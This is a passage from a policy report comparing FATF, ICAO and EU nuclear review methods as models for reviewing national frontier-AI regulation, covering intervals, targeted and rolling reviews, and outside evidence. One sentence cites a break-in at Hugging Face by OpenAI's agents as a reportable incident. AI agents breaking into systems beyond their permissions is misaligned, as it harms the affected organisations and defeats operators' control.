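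The burden falls mostly on small administrations because much of the work is the same whatever the size of the country. If a review takes *w* person-years of the regulator's time, the regulator has *n* staff and the interval is *T* years, the share of staff time that goes into reviews is

*w* / (*n* × *T*)

If each review took one person-year, a regulator with four staff would spend 25% of its time on annual reviews, but about 4% on reviews every six years. Annual reviews could therefore occupy one of the four people a small country had hired to write its incident rules. For a unit of 36, the size of the European Commission's AI evaluation team in August 2026, even annual reviews would take less than 3% of staff time.

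Review bodies can reduce this burden without making findings less often. U4 cites the review of the Inter-American Convention against Corruption, in which governments may refer to answers they have already given to other bodies. U4 also recommends that follow-up questionnaires focus on what has changed. A small AI regulator could likewise send the same documents to several organisations and confirm each year that most of its earlier answers still hold. The IMF and WTO also allow some members longer intervals, which helps many small countries.

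The time a government needs also depends partly on when it must next explain itself. The Commission's decision on the EU's compute threshold, for example, had no deadline and was slow. Some of the one to three years is therefore unavoidable legislative work, and some is delay that an earlier review might reduce. The share of each varies by country, and a single interval for all countries can't separate necessary work from delay.

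### Who else uses the findings

A stronger reply is that reviews have readers besides the government under review. A country that must decide this month whether to sell advanced chips to a neighbour needs to know whether the neighbour can supervise the developers who will use them. Whether the neighbour has had time to pass a law makes no difference to that decision.

The existing systems give this reply some support. When a consultation is overdue, IMF rules provide for an informal Board briefing based on public data rather than consultation with the member. If there isn't enough information, the IMF announces that no briefing took place. The briefing can't improve the member's policies directly, so its value is in informing everyone else.

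The Global Health Security Agenda, an international partnership, uses external evaluations as a baseline for countries' capacities and the yearly self-reports as one source of informal updates, according to its *Where are we now?*. At the WTO, Karlas and Parízek (2019) found that other members' participation in trade policy reviews rose sharply over the first 20 years. This shows that governments find the reviews worth attending, but it doesn't show that the findings change their decisions.

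The reply works only if outsiders can read the report. It fails for much of the corruption convention, where only 48 of the 77 countries known to have completed their second-cycle reviews had published the full text by November 2025. Readers also need to trust the findings, and a government's rating of itself is a weak basis for an export decision.

A repeated finding can also mean something different a year later. In 2025, it mattered little that a law didn't require tests for AI self-improvement, but by November 2026 the same gap left a current risk unchecked. An outside government would want to know that the gap remained, even if the country's bill was making normal progress.

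A permanent team can check a short list of facts each year without doing a full review. The list could include whether a duty exists, whether a regulator still has its staff and whether a bill has passed, and the government could be asked for corrections. If the team published two months after its cut-off date, its findings would be eight months old on average, compared with 14 months for annual evaluations under the FATF's procedure. Assessments of effectiveness could follow every three years or so, when the regulator had enough cases to examine.

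A review could punish a government for a delay it can't avoid, especially if trade depends on the result. Assessors could reduce this risk by listing with each gap the date they last confirmed it and the date by which the country should close it. Exporters could take precautions from the first date, while the review body would wait until the second to criticise the government for not acting.

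## Targeted reviews of one subject in the states that matter most

A review body can also save time with targeted reviews, which cover one subject, selected countries, or both. A small team can repeat them every year while full evaluations continue at their own pace. The FATF changed its standard mid-round to cover a new technology, crypto-assets, and has reviewed countries' rules on them in this way since 2020. This is probably the closest precedent for frontier AI.

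### How the FATF tracked its crypto rules

In October 2018 the FATF extended Recommendation 15, on new technologies, to crypto-assets (which it calls "virtual assets") and to companies that provide services in them, such as exchanges. It added detailed rules in June 2019. A country must assess the risks and then either ban these companies or license and supervise them. Companies it permits must follow the "Travel Rule", which requires them to pass on information about the sender and the recipient when they send crypto-assets for a customer.

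Assessors did not get an updated Methodology until October 2019, according to FATF (2020). Many countries had had their fourth-round evaluation by then. Except in follow-up, nobody would have looked at their crypto rules until the fifth round. The FATF therefore set up a contact group to promote the new rules and agreed to check progress after 12 months.

The FATF surveyed governments in March 2020 and released the results on 7 July, about 13 months after it had finished the rules (FATF, 2020). Of the 54 jurisdictions that replied, 35 said they had put the rules into law. A year later the count was 58 of 128 (FATF, 2021). The share fell from 65% to 45% because all 74 additional replies came from members of the FATF's regional sister bodies, and only a third of respondents from those bodies had acted. Among the FATF's own 38 members, the number rose from 25 to 28.

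The FATF has continued to publish regular "targeted updates", the seventh on 16 July 2026 (FATF (2026)). Its first two reviews found no need for more than technical changes to the standard, but the FATF could still change its questions as the market changed, whereas assessors in a full evaluation have to keep to the frozen text. By 2026 the FATF was asking whether countries license the issuers of stablecoins, which are crypto-assets designed to keep a steady value against something else, such as the dollar.

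### Survey answers, ratings and a public table

The seventh update, FATF (2026), draws mainly on a survey and on ratings for Recommendation 15. In 2026, 147 of the 205 jurisdictions in the FATF's global network answered the survey. Governments report on themselves, and the FATF does not verify their answers. The FATF assumes that the 58 jurisdictions that did not reply have made no progress. The ratings come from published evaluations and follow-up reports, which covered 149 jurisdictions by April 2026. Experts from other countries check these ratings, but some date from 2020.

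Since March 2024 the FATF has also published a table that names countries. It shows whether each has assessed the risks, passed a licensing law, inspected companies, taken enforcement action and adopted the Travel Rule. Governments answer "yes", "no" or "in progress", and the FATF adds the country's latest rating and the year of that rating. For the first edition it asked governments for basic evidence, such as a link to the law. FATF (2024) warned readers that the table does not replace a mutual evaluation and that they should check the information themselves.

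The table covers all FATF members plus other jurisdictions with "materially important" crypto activity. The WTO uses a country's share of trade to decide how often to review it, whereas the FATF uses size to decide whether to include it at all. A jurisdiction qualifies in either of two ways:

- companies based there handle more than 0.25% of global trading volume;
- it has a large number of users, which at first meant more than one million. Since 2025 it has meant a place among the top 30 jurisdictions for ownership and adoption, because the FATF could no longer get the user counts free of charge.

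To measure trading, the FATF took the 207 companies with the largest daily volumes in 2022 and assigned most of them to the country where they were incorporated. It divided the volume of the 15 largest, each with more than 2% of the market, equally among the countries where they were incorporated, licensed or registered. It then dropped any country that did not also appear in data from companies that analyse crypto transactions. Twenty jurisdictions outside the FATF's membership remained. The FATF added nine in 2025 and two in 2026. The 69 jurisdictions now in the table account for about 97% of the market.

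The 2026 survey ran from February to June, so all the answers were less than six months old at publication, compared with at least eight months for the facts in a full evaluation.

### More laws, little more enforcement

The 2026 update rated 149 jurisdictions on their compliance with Recommendation 15. One was fully compliant, 51 were largely compliant (34%), 64 partially compliant (43%) and 33 non-compliant (22%). Of the 138 jurisdictions rated in the previous update, FATF (2025), 40 were largely compliant (29%), 68 partially compliant (49%) and 29 non-compliant (21%).

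| Year | Jurisdictions rated | Fully or largely compliant | Partially or non-compliant | Travel Rule law, of survey respondents | Of those with a law, had acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 98 | 25 | 73 | 35 of 90 | No figure |
| 2024 | 130 | 33 | 97 | 65 of 94 | 17 of 65 |
| 2025 | 138 | 41 | 97 | 85 of 117 | 35 of 85 |
| 2026 | 149 | 52 | 97 | 91 of 109 | 36 of 91 |

The number of jurisdictions that fall short has been 97 for three years in a row. Their share fell from 75% (FATF, 2024) to 65% by 2026 only because more jurisdictions had a rating. The 97 are not all the same countries, since some improved and others received a poor first rating.

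The share of respondents with a Travel Rule law rose from 73% to 83% in the last year, partly because the number of respondents fell from 117 in 2025 to 109. Six more jurisdictions reported a law, bringing the total to 91, which would have been 78% of 117 respondents. The FATF also says that 129 jurisdictions answered its Travel Rule questions, so the 109 presumably exclude those that ban crypto companies altogether.

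Enforcement has almost stopped spreading. Drawing on that year's update, Regulation Tomorrow (2024) reported that 17 of the 65 jurisdictions with a Travel Rule law had issued findings or taken other action against companies over it. The number rose to 35 in 2025 but only to 36 in 2026. The FATF suggests that many laws are new and that supervisors may still be helping companies to comply. This can explain only part of the gap between the number of jurisdictions with a law and the number enforcing one, because 65 already had a law in 2024.

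Assessors also take a less favourable view than governments do:

| Subject | Governments' own answers, 2026 | Assessors' ratings, to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 124 of 145 have done one (86%) | 48 of 149 meet or mostly meet the criterion (32%) |
| Licensing | 95 of 130 require it (73%) | 59 of 149 (40%) |
| Travel Rule | 91 of 109 have a law (83%) | 43 of 149 (29%) |

These columns are not strictly comparable. Some ratings are years older than the survey, and assessors apply wider criteria. For risk assessment, they also ask whether the country acts on the result, and their Travel Rule criterion includes other duties, such as checks on customers. But the gaps are large, and the FATF itself suggested in 2025 that governments might be giving inflated answers. Belgium, for example, reported a licensing law, enforcement action and a Travel Rule law in 2024 and 2025, but assessors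 then rated it non-compliant in its 2025 evaluation.

Even without inflated answers, a survey can suggest progress that did not happen. The share of respondents with a risk assessment rose from 76% in 2025 to 86% in 2026 because fewer governments answered, while the number with an assessment stayed at 124. Changes in wording can also affect the results. In 2025, 47 jurisdictions said they required licences for some decentralised finance (crypto services that run largely on software without an obvious operator). In 2026, after the FATF changed the questions, only four said they had imposed such a requirement.

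Some mistakes probably come from working quickly. The 2026 summary reports that "almost half" of countries with a Travel Rule law have not enforced it, but the figure in the main text is 55 of 91, or 60%. The summary also reports no progress in enforcement among countries that ban crypto companies, but the main text shows 16 of 21 taking action, up from nine of 17.

### Slow detection and slow compliance

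Nearly eight years after the FATF first changed the standard, about two-thirds of rated jurisdictions still fell short of it. Some of that time passed before anyone had published a finding on a country, and some passed afterward, while the government failed to act. More frequent reviews can shorten only the first delay, so the shortfall does not by itself show that yearly reviews are too slow.

The FATF published overall totals years before it published a comparison of countries. Within 13 months of finishing its detailed rules, it had reported that 19 of 54 reporting jurisdictions had no rules in force, but its 2020 review did not assess individual countries. By then, only Switzerland and the United States had follow-up reports under the new rules. Switzerland's appeared in January 2020, seven months after the FATF finished the rules, which shows that a narrow check can be fast. A bank that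 wanted to compare many countries had to wait until March 2024, almost five years after the rules, for a table. The FATF had collected governments' answers since 2020 and could have published names much earlier. It didn't, mainly because governments had not agreed to a public table, and the FATF did not adopt the plan that led to one until February 2023 (FATF (2024)).

Individual countries show how the two delays differ:

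| Jurisdiction | Earliest rating in the FATF's tables | Position in July 2026 | Main delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seychelles | Non-compliant, 2020 | Largely compliant | Compliance |
| Vietnam | Non-compliant, 2022 | No licensing law, no Travel Rule law | Compliance |
| Belgium | Non-compliant, 2025 | Reports both laws | Detection and compliance |
| Singapore | Largely compliant, 2026 | Largely compliant | Detection |
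| Spain, South Korea | None | Report both laws | Detection |

Assessors found the gaps in Seychelles and Vietnam within about three years of the 2019 rules. Seychelles then took about six years to reach a satisfactory rating, and Vietnam still has no law. Singapore's rules may have been good for years before 2026, but nobody had published a rating to confirm it. Greece, Portugal and Saudi Arabia, all FATF members, also still had no published rating in July 2026.

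The tables also give a rough idea of how long countries take to act once the FATF has named them. In the March 2024 table, 16 jurisdictions had no Travel Rule law. By July 2026, 11 of them reported having one, including Australia, Brazil, South Africa and Türkiye. Argentina, Colombia, Russia, Thailand and Vietnam did not. About two-thirds of the group therefore reported a law in a little over two years, which is consistent with the one to three years that new legislation usually takes.

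Public naming may have helped, but the tables are not enough to prove it. Ten of the 16 were already working on a law in 2024, and the FATF left no comparable group of countries unnamed. The EU also adopted one Travel Rule regulation for all its members in 2023, so a single decision may account for many of the new laws that year.

A survey of one subject can show within months which governments admit to having no rule, which is encouraging for AI. It can't show whether existing rules work, and it won't make a reluctant government pass one. For that, the country has to face consequences, and the FATF's table imposes none itself. The FATF tells governments only that they may treat crypto companies from countries without effective licensing as a higher risk.

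### A narrower subject with a real check

The EU's nuclear safety directive, as amended in 2014, requires member states to hold a topical peer review, which covers a single technical topic, at least every six years. The first began in 2017 and concerned the ageing of nuclear reactors. It covered each country's general programme for managing ageing and four kinds of component: electrical cables, concealed pipes, reactor pressure vessels and concrete containment structures.

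Each country finished a report on its own reactors by the end of 2017. Experts from the other countries read the reports, sent written questions and met the report writers at a workshop in May 2018. The group of European nuclear regulators that ran the review published the results in October, about ten months after the national reports. The second review, on fire protection, started in 2023.

In such a review, foreign specialists question a country on how it inspects a particular kind of pipe, so it cannot simply answer "yes". Selecting countries is also simpler than it is for the FATF, because a country takes part if it has reactors, which are hard to hide or move. The six-year gap between topics is suitable for ageing concrete but far too long for AI. The work took less than a year, though, so an AI body could use the same method with a new topic every year, or run two topics at once with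 different experts.

Targeted reviews take a lot of expert time per topic, and reviewers who spend months on one danger may miss another. A shallow yearly survey of several subjects could help the body choose the one that needs specialists.

### Which states and which question for AI

The states that matter most for frontier AI are those where the developers are based and those with the computing power to train the models. The United States and China come first in both groups. The United Kingdom would qualify as the home of Google DeepMind, and the EU could be reviewed as one jurisdiction on the duties that the AI Act sets for all its members. Other states would qualify because they host large data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates, where American and Emirati companies are building one of the biggest. A first list might have about a dozen entries, compared with 69 in the FATF's table.

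The FATF's way of counting would not work well for AI. If a crypto company with 2% of the world market operates in nine countries, the FATF's formula assigns each country 0.22%, which is below the threshold. An AI developer may have its headquarters in one state, train its models in a second and rent more computers in a third. Each state controls something that the others don't, so a review should count the developer or data centre in full for every state involved.

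The list also has to use newer data than the FATF's did. The FATF's first table came out in March 2024 and used trading data from 2022, which were then 15 to 26 months old. A company can build and fill a large data centre in that time.

A good question for the first review would address a danger that older rules miss and ask for facts that outsiders can check. One example is "Must a developer test a model for the ability to speed up AI research before using it internally, and which authority sees the results?" The question covers internal use because a developer can benefit from such a model long before releasing it. Each government would supply the text of the duty, the name of the authority and the date the authority last received or demanded a result. A government without such a duty could say so in one line.

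Belgium's experience is a reason to check the answers. If two reviewers needed two weeks per state to read the law and speak to the regulator and at least one developer, three pairs could cover 12 states in eight weeks. The two weeks are a guess, but even at four weeks per state, the review would be much faster than a full evaluation. The body could ask the same question for several years so that answers stay comparable, and add a second question each year about a new development.

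Non-participation is a bigger risk for an AI review than it was for the FATF. The FATF could still report on most of the crypto market when 58 jurisdictions ignored its survey. An AI review of a dozen states would omit much of what it was meant to cover if it lacked the United States or China. When a government refuses to answer, the reviewers could write its entry from public sources and say so. Public sources would often be enough to describe a law, but they would be unlikely to show whether a regulator had seen a confidential test result.

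### A state left off the list

Cambodia shows how selection by size can miss a dangerous weak point. The FATF left it out of the March 2024 table because it did not meet the criteria for trading or users. The FATF had checked its selection against data from the crypto-analysis companies and found no important jurisdiction missing. Yet according to the 2026 update, one financial group based in Cambodia laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, including at least $37 million that North Korean hackers had stolen. The FATF did not add Cambodia to the table until June 2025.

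Listing Cambodia in the table earlier might not have prevented this. Assessors had already rated it non-compliant in 2021, so other governments had a warning. But the FATF chose countries by size alone and stated that its data did not measure the risk of crime. A rule that also included any jurisdiction with a failing rating and signs of misuse could have put Cambodia in the first table.

Companies can also move to avoid rules. In its 2021 review, as quoted by Forkast, the FATF warned that a jurisdiction that takes no action could become a "safe haven" for unregulated crypto companies. An AI developer is harder to move than a crypto exchange because it needs chips, electricity and skilled staff, but it can still rent a data centre abroad. A state that wants investment may advertise its lack of rules. If reviewers look only at the dozen largest states, they might not notice such a state until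 it hosts a major training run.

A review body could reduce this risk by asking every other state each year whether it hosts or has approved a data centre above a set size. It could check the answers against chip exporters' sales records. It could then add any state with a new large data centre to the list without waiting for the next annual selection.

Listed states can also extend their rules beyond their borders. In the FATF's 2026 survey, 39 of 114 jurisdictions with licensing rules said those rules also cover some crypto companies based abroad. For AI, a listed state could require its developers to run the same tests wherever they train a model, and require foreign developers to show test results before they offer a model to its residents. These requirements would also help with models that need too little computing power to put their home state on any list, but they would not stop someone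 from downloading a model that a developer in an unlisted state had published for anyone to use.

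## Rolling reviews that gather evidence all the time

A targeted review can miss a state that isn't on its list. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, tries to monitor all 193 of its member states through a rolling review, which has no fixed rounds. Governments send in evidence all the time, and ICAO uses it to decide which states to visit. ICAO previously audited every state once in a six-year cycle, so its records show what happened when it switched to a rolling review.

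### Why ICAO gave up its six-year cycle

ICAO's safety audits examine governments, not airlines. Auditors ask whether a state has adequate aviation law and whether its authorities license, inspect and, if necessary, penalise the companies they supervise. ICAO started the audits in January 1999, and at first they covered only personnel licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. In 2005 it extended them to all its safety standards and began a cycle of about 40 audits a year that ran until December 2010.

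The cycle was only half finished in September 2007 when ICAO's Assembly, in which all member states meet, concluded that six years between audits was too long, according to ICAO Journal's *The USOAP Evolved* (2010). In Resolution A36-4, the Assembly told ICAO's governing Council to study other methods, including continuous monitoring.

Donoghue (2010) gives two further reasons in *A New Approach*. The cycle was expensive, and it gave every state the same attention, although some needed little and others needed frequent help. Henry Gourdji, who ran the audits, told him that ICAO could not return to a state for six years even if it had the staff. The audits had also shown that states with poor results tended to have the worst accident records, which was a good argument for concentrating on those states.

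A second resolution in 2010 confirmed the change and led to a two-year transition. Each government had to sign a new agreement, appoint a national coordinator, update its plans for fixing old problems and answer the audit questions online. Some governments thought two years was too short and asked for as many as six. ICAO kept to two and launched the new method in January 2013, more than five years after the Assembly asked for alternatives. An AI review body that began with fixed rounds and hoped to change later could lose a similar amount of time.

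### How continuous monitoring works

ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* and its papers for the 2025 Assembly describe the main steps:

1. **Protocol questions.** ICAO turns its standards into questions that a state either passes or fails. Some ask about laws and organisation, others about inspections and the correction of safety problems. The 2020 edition had 790.
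2. **Self-assessment.** The government answers these questions on ICAO's online platform, attaches evidence and fills in a separate questionnaire about aviation in the country.
3. **Mandatory information requests.** If ICAO needs a document or an explanation to assess a state, it can require the government to supply it.
4. **Corrective action plans.** The government uploads a plan for each failed question. ICAO decides whether the plan is good enough and later checks whether the government has carried it out.
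5. **Choice of states.** Every year ICAO sets priorities by looking at past results, the amount of aviation in each state, progress on known problems and other signs of risk.
6. **Off-site validation.** Experts check evidence of corrections without travelling. ICAO limits this to questions that need no visit, mainly those about laws, regulations, policies and procedures.
7. **Visits.** A validation mission checks corrections on the spot, whereas a full audit reassesses the whole system and a focused audit covers part of it. The government has 45 days to comment on the draft report.

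The result is a score for effective implementation:

effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions / applicable questions × 100

This score changes only after ICAO has verified the evidence, so a government can't raise it by giving itself better answers. According to ICAO's *Evolution of the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) Continuous Monitoring Approach* (2025), ICAO does not validate the answers states enter, and uses them only to choose states, decide what to examine and prepare for visits. Verification makes the score more reliable than the yearly health reports in which governments score themselves.

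Only ICAO and the state concerned can see most of these entries unless the state agrees to release them, so other governments may not see the newest evidence. A similar system would not help an exporter of AI chips if the recent entries stayed private and the exporter could see only the older, verified score.

The score can also look more current than it is. Suppose a state passes 500 of 790 applicable questions, for a score of 63.3%. It then rewrites some regulations, and ICAO checks the documents and passes it on 20 more questions. The score rises to 65.8%, but if the last audit was 12 years ago, the other 770 answers are still 12 years old. If the inspectorate has since lost so many staff that the state would now fail 40 questions it once passed, its true score is 60.8%. An AI review body should therefore print a date next to every answer, not just the total.

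### Fewer audits after the change

ICAO now audits far fewer states each year than it did under the old cycle. The figures for 2013 to 2017 come from an expert group's review in ICAO's *Report on the Evolution of the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)*, those for 2018 from ICAO's *Safety Monitoring*, and those for 2022 to 2024 from ICAO (2025).

| Period | Audits a year | Validation missions a year | Off-site validations a year |
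|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle that ended in 2010 | About 40 | No figure | No figure |
| 2013–2017 | 9 | 18 | No figure |
| 2018 | 13 | 15 | 20 |
| 2022–2024 | 14, including 2 focused audits | 5 | 5 |

ICAO counts 97 activities between 2022 and 2024, including 14 workshops, six assessments of national safety programmes and four mandatory information requests. The other 73, or about 24 a year, were audits and validations. Even with the smaller checks included, that is fewer than the 40 full audits a year ICAO did under the old cycle.

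In its report on those three years, ICAO wrote that the programme had fully recovered from the Covid-19 pandemic. This is true of full audits, which reached 15 in 2024. But validation missions had fallen from 15 in 2018 to five, and off-site validations from 20 to three.

ICAO did 36 full audits in the three years. At that rate it would need about 16 years to audit all 193 members once, longer than the FATF's upper guideline of 11 years between evaluations. Some states have probably waited that long already. By the end of 2024 ICAO had audited 187 states at some point, but only 159 had received any activity under the continuous method. So at least 28 of the audited states had received neither a visit nor an off-site check since the change. Their last audits probably date from the old cycle, which would make those audits 14 to 20 years old.

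ICAO made the change partly to do fewer audits and spare states repetitive ones. It also wanted to return sooner to states that needed attention, and in some cases it has. It audited Argentina in 2022 and sent a validation mission in 2023. Albania had an audit in 2022 and a mission in 2024, and Botswana had a mission in 2022 and an audit in 2024. Under the old cycle, these states might have waited six years for another visit.

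So the change has produced newer findings for the states ICAO chooses and older ones for many others. Whether this is an improvement overall depends on how well ICAO chooses and how much can change unnoticed in the other states.

### How much an old score can hide

New audits suggest that a state's score can change a lot. ICAO compared scores from its 2022–2024 audits with each state's previous score. In 25 cases the score rose, by an average of 11.2 points, and in 17 it fell, by an average of 17.0. The overall average barely moved because the rises and falls almost cancel out, but individual scores changed by an average of 13.5 points in one direction or the other. Some of this may reflect different questions or stricter auditors, and ICAO doesn't choose which states to audit at random. Still, anyone who relied on the old scores was often badly wrong about individual states.

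Only an audit is likely to find a decline, because validation missions and off-site checks deal with problems that a state says it has fixed and seldom give ICAO a reason to reopen questions the state has already passed. The expert group found that 27 of 44 repeat audits between 2013 and 2017 lowered the state's score. ICAO's continuous monitoring did not remove this bias towards finding improvement, which FATF follow-up shares.

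The group, which finished its work in 2018, warned that scores could become too old to reflect a state's oversight. It proposed several kinds of shorter visit:

- one- or two-day checks of a few questions that a state had passed, which staff could do while they were in the region anyway;
- audits of about five working days on the most important questions, with two neighbouring states in one trip;
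- follow-up audits that go through all the failed questions again, particularly if ICAO hasn't visited for more than six years.

ICAO partly adopted the second idea, conducting six focused audits in 2022 and 2023 but none in 2024. Its list of activities for those years has no separate entry for the first, although that is the cheapest way to detect a decline.

A review body can estimate how many passed answers to recheck. If a state has *n* passed answers, *d* of them are no longer true and reviewers recheck *k* at random, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

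1 − (1 − *d*/*n*)^*k*

If three of 30 passed answers are out of date, rechecking five at random gives about a 43% chance of finding at least one of them, and rechecking ten gives a 72% chance. Random checks would also make it harder for a government to predict which answers it can neglect.

### More paperwork and late postponements

The expert group also thought the system gave governments too much work. It had about 1,000 questions at the time, and several were nearly the same. A state could face 13 questions about granting exemptions from its rules, for example, and agencies sometimes had to upload separate copies of the same evidence. The group wanted 10–20% fewer questions, and the 2020 edition had about a fifth fewer.

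Some states also write documents to satisfy the auditors. ICAO found that guidance for inspectors of air traffic services and related facilities often copied the audit questions instead of telling inspectors what to check and how. A government can therefore upload a complete set of documents even if its inspectors don't know how to do an inspection.

Scores for the parts of oversight that can be shown in documents have risen faster than scores for practice. Across 159 states, average scores for laws, organisation, staff qualifications and guidance rose by 9.6 percentage points between 2014 and 2024, while those for licensing, inspections and fixing safety problems rose by 3.7. Practice may be harder to improve. Off-site validation probably also adds to the difference, because ICAO can confirm a new regulation without a visit but usually needs one to confirm that inspections have improved.

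Reviewers can't avoid this by choosing visits well if governments then postpone them. ICAO announces the next year's audits in June, but many states ask for a postponement too late for it to prepare an audit elsewhere. It postponed ten activities in the safety programme at states' request between 2022 and 2024. In its separate aviation security programme, states asked to postpone about 30% of audits. ICAO told the 2025 Assembly that this reduced the number of audits and made its results less timely. In the 2023 edition of its audit manual, ICAO had already asked for at least 120 days' notice and invited states that gave less to pay the costs it couldn't recover. ICAO gives the reason for each postponement in its published plan, but only member states can read the plan.

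Staffing is another limit, because experts still have to read and check the evidence that continuous collection brings in. ICAO had 114 auditors on its roster at the end of 2024, many of them on loan from governments, and 34 of the 114 were 60 or older. ICAO reported that retirements and a budget with no nominal growth had made it hard to cope with the expected work.

### Evidence from outside governments

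States can't set their own scores, but they provide much of the information ICAO uses to decide which countries to audit. A government might therefore delay an audit by reporting no problems. ICAO reduces this risk by using evidence from other sources, such as accident records, an airline industry audit scheme, and ramp inspections, in which officials check foreign aircraft on the ground. If inspectors elsewhere keep finding faults in a country's aircraft, its regulator may be doing a poor job, even if the government reports no problems.

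Some governments object to this. In *Safety Data and Information from External Stakeholders in Support of USOAP CMA* (2025), South Africa asked ICAO to judge a state's oversight only on ICAO's own audits and to exclude outside data from its safety briefings. It argued that the outside programmes don't cover everyone, since some states have no airline that flies to Europe and some airlines don't belong to the industry association.

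This is a reasonable objection to using such data in a rating, since a state could have a clean record just because nobody inspects its aircraft abroad. The objection is weaker when the data is used to choose visits, because a false alarm leads to an inquiry and doesn't lower anyone's score. South Africa also noted that the findings of outside programmes can differ from ICAO's audits of the same state. Because so many audits are old, such a difference may be the best sign that ICAO should look at the state again.

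An AI review body could use outside evidence in the same way. If a foreign AI institute tested a model and found a dangerous ability that the developer's home regulator had apparently missed, reviewers would have reason to examine how that regulator works. They shouldn't lower the country's rating on that evidence alone, since countries without a frontier developer would never face such a test.

### What could arrive continuously for AI

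Much of the evidence on national AI rules already exists in public or in a regulator's files. ICAO's division between off-site checks and visits suggests how reviewers could handle it:

| Evidence | How it could arrive | What reviewers could check from a distance | What needs a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws in force | Monthly checks of official legal databases | The wording and dates of each duty | How the regulator interprets unclear duties |
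| Regulator's staff | Quarterly figures from the government | Budgets, vacancies and published staff lists | Whether staff can judge a developer's tests |
| Incident reports | Monthly counts, with dates of receipt and closure | Whether known incidents appear in the count | The files and the regulator's response |
| Safety frameworks | Automatic copies of developers' published versions | Every change in the text | Whether the regulator questioned the change |
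| Test results | Developers' system cards and AI institutes' reports | Published methods and scores | Confidential results and test conditions |

Laws and safety frameworks are the easiest to track because reviewers don't need the government's help. If a developer removes a commitment, reviewers could notice within days and ask the regulator about it. Reviewers rely more on the government for staff numbers, but the government takes a risk if it gives a false figure when budgets and job advertisements are public.

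Incident counts are harder to interpret. A rise may mean more accidents, better reporting or a wider legal definition, and zero may mean that nobody reports anything. Reviewers could start with public incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and ask whether and when the responsible regulator received a report. This would test the reporting system without opening confidential files. But it wouldn't show how many other incidents stayed secret, so reviewers would still need to see some files during a visit.

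If governments answered the review body's questions every three months and it published the answers one month after each deadline, the published information would be one to four months old, or 2.5 months on average. Assessments of the regulator's competence would still be as old as the last visit. Printing the dates of the answers and the visit separately would stop readers from assuming that a recent staff figure meant someone had recently checked the staff's work.

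The form would have to be short. If each answer took an hour, completing a 30-question form four times a year would take 120 hours, or about three weeks of one person's time. Answering ICAO's 790 questions once would take nearly five months. The hour is only a guess, but a regulator with four staff could manage the 30-question form and would struggle with ICAO's.

The questions also need to change faster than ICAO's do. ICAO used its 2020 questions for all its audits and validations from 2022 to 2024 and kept them in use until July 2025. It published the new set more than eight months before the switch to give states time to prepare. If an AI questionnaire stayed the same for four years, reviewers could collect new answers every quarter and still miss a danger such as AI self-improvement, so they should add a few questions each quarter to a fixed core.

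### What a public-source index can replace

Researchers can follow some of this evidence without any agreement among governments. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which involved universities and companies from several countries, used public information to assess 24 countries, including the United States and China. It came out in November and covered evidence up to 31 August, so its facts were about two to three months old at publication. The organisation plans to publish a report every year. The findings in its latest report would then be eight or nine months old on average, far newer than those in FATF reports.

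The index measures "governance readiness", meaning publicly verifiable arrangements for dealing with frontier AI risks. It has 22 indicators in six areas, divided into 130 smaller items, each with a suggested source. An item might cover whether a law requires companies to report incidents, whether reporting covers near misses, or whether officials responded to incidents in public databases.

| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements, of 24 |
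|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Detecting and monitoring risks | 16 |
| Resources and capacity to implement policy | 7 |
| Incident reporting and sharing of near misses | 6 |
| Limits on permissions and deployment | 5 |

These results agree with Schwab and colleagues' finding that few countries bind developers to specific safety duties. Reviewers could use such an index to prepare a country's file, find missing laws and decide what to ask on a visit. It could replace much of the first reading of legislation. Because it also draws on penalty decisions and incident databases, it gives some evidence of practice, which a list of laws does not.

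The assessment could not replace a rating against an agreed standard. The World Internet Conference says it is not a ranking or a judgment of any country's capacity, and that it covers companies and researchers as well as governments. A country can therefore get credit for a transparency report that a local developer published voluntarily. A review of state obligations would have to count voluntary reports like this separately from those required by law.

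The items can also measure less than their headings suggest. The five under "Standard-setting and dynamic updating capacity" cover whether a country has national AI standards, takes part in an international standards committee, has a certification or testing scheme, has issued or revised standards, and has a plan for more. They don't measure how quickly the country updates its rules, so it could meet all five and still take years to change a compute threshold. To measure that speed, reviewers would need the date someone first showed that each rule was out of date and the date the new version took effect.

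An index of public sources also favours governments that publish a lot. It might miss a regulator that quietly made a developer fix a dangerous model, yet it would show a regulator as active if it issued a long plan and did nothing. The items on institutions cover budgets and training for civil servants but not how many technical experts the regulator employs or whether they can run a test.

The reviewers' independence also matters. China was one of the countries assessed, the writing group came mainly from Chinese institutions, and Chinese AI developers such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent contributed. This doesn't show that the results are biased, and anyone can check a public source. But a government that lost trade because of a poor result would have good reason to ask who had judged it. It would also want a chance to correct mistakes before publication, as governments can in the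 FATF's reviews.

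## Triggered reviews opened by an event

ICAO plans its audits a year ahead, so its auditors may reach a country many months after something goes wrong there. A triggered review starts when a defined event happens, even if the country's next review is years away. It can cut the time it takes to detect a problem to weeks, but only if someone learns of the event and is willing to report it.

Whoever writes a trigger has to decide which event counts, who may declare that it has happened, how soon the reviewers must report and what they may examine. Existing rules differ widely on all four:

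| Rule | Event | Who opens the review | Time taken or allowed | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATF clause on diminished compliance | A significant fall in a country's compliance | The Plenary, after a member or the secretariat raises it | No deadline | The Recommendation or outcome affected |
| ICAO significant safety concern | A state lets a company operate below minimum standards, at immediate risk to safety | ICAO | Five months from audit to public notice for Thailand in 2015 | The state's oversight of that activity |
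| EU nuclear stress tests | The Fukushima accident | EU heads of government | 13 months after the accident | How plants would withstand extreme events |
| Extraordinary meeting on nuclear safety | The Fukushima accident | The treaty's members | 17 months after the accident | Six topics, including national regulators |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Suspected breach of the treaty | Any member state | 30 days after the inspection | A site that the accuser names |

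### Triggers that an institution can pull

The FATF's clause covers a country that weakens its law between evaluations. Examples in the FATF procedures include the repeal of important parts of the law and court rulings that reduce investigators' powers. Any member or the secretariat can raise the matter at any time. The secretariat then asks the country for comments and writes a paper, and the Plenary decides.

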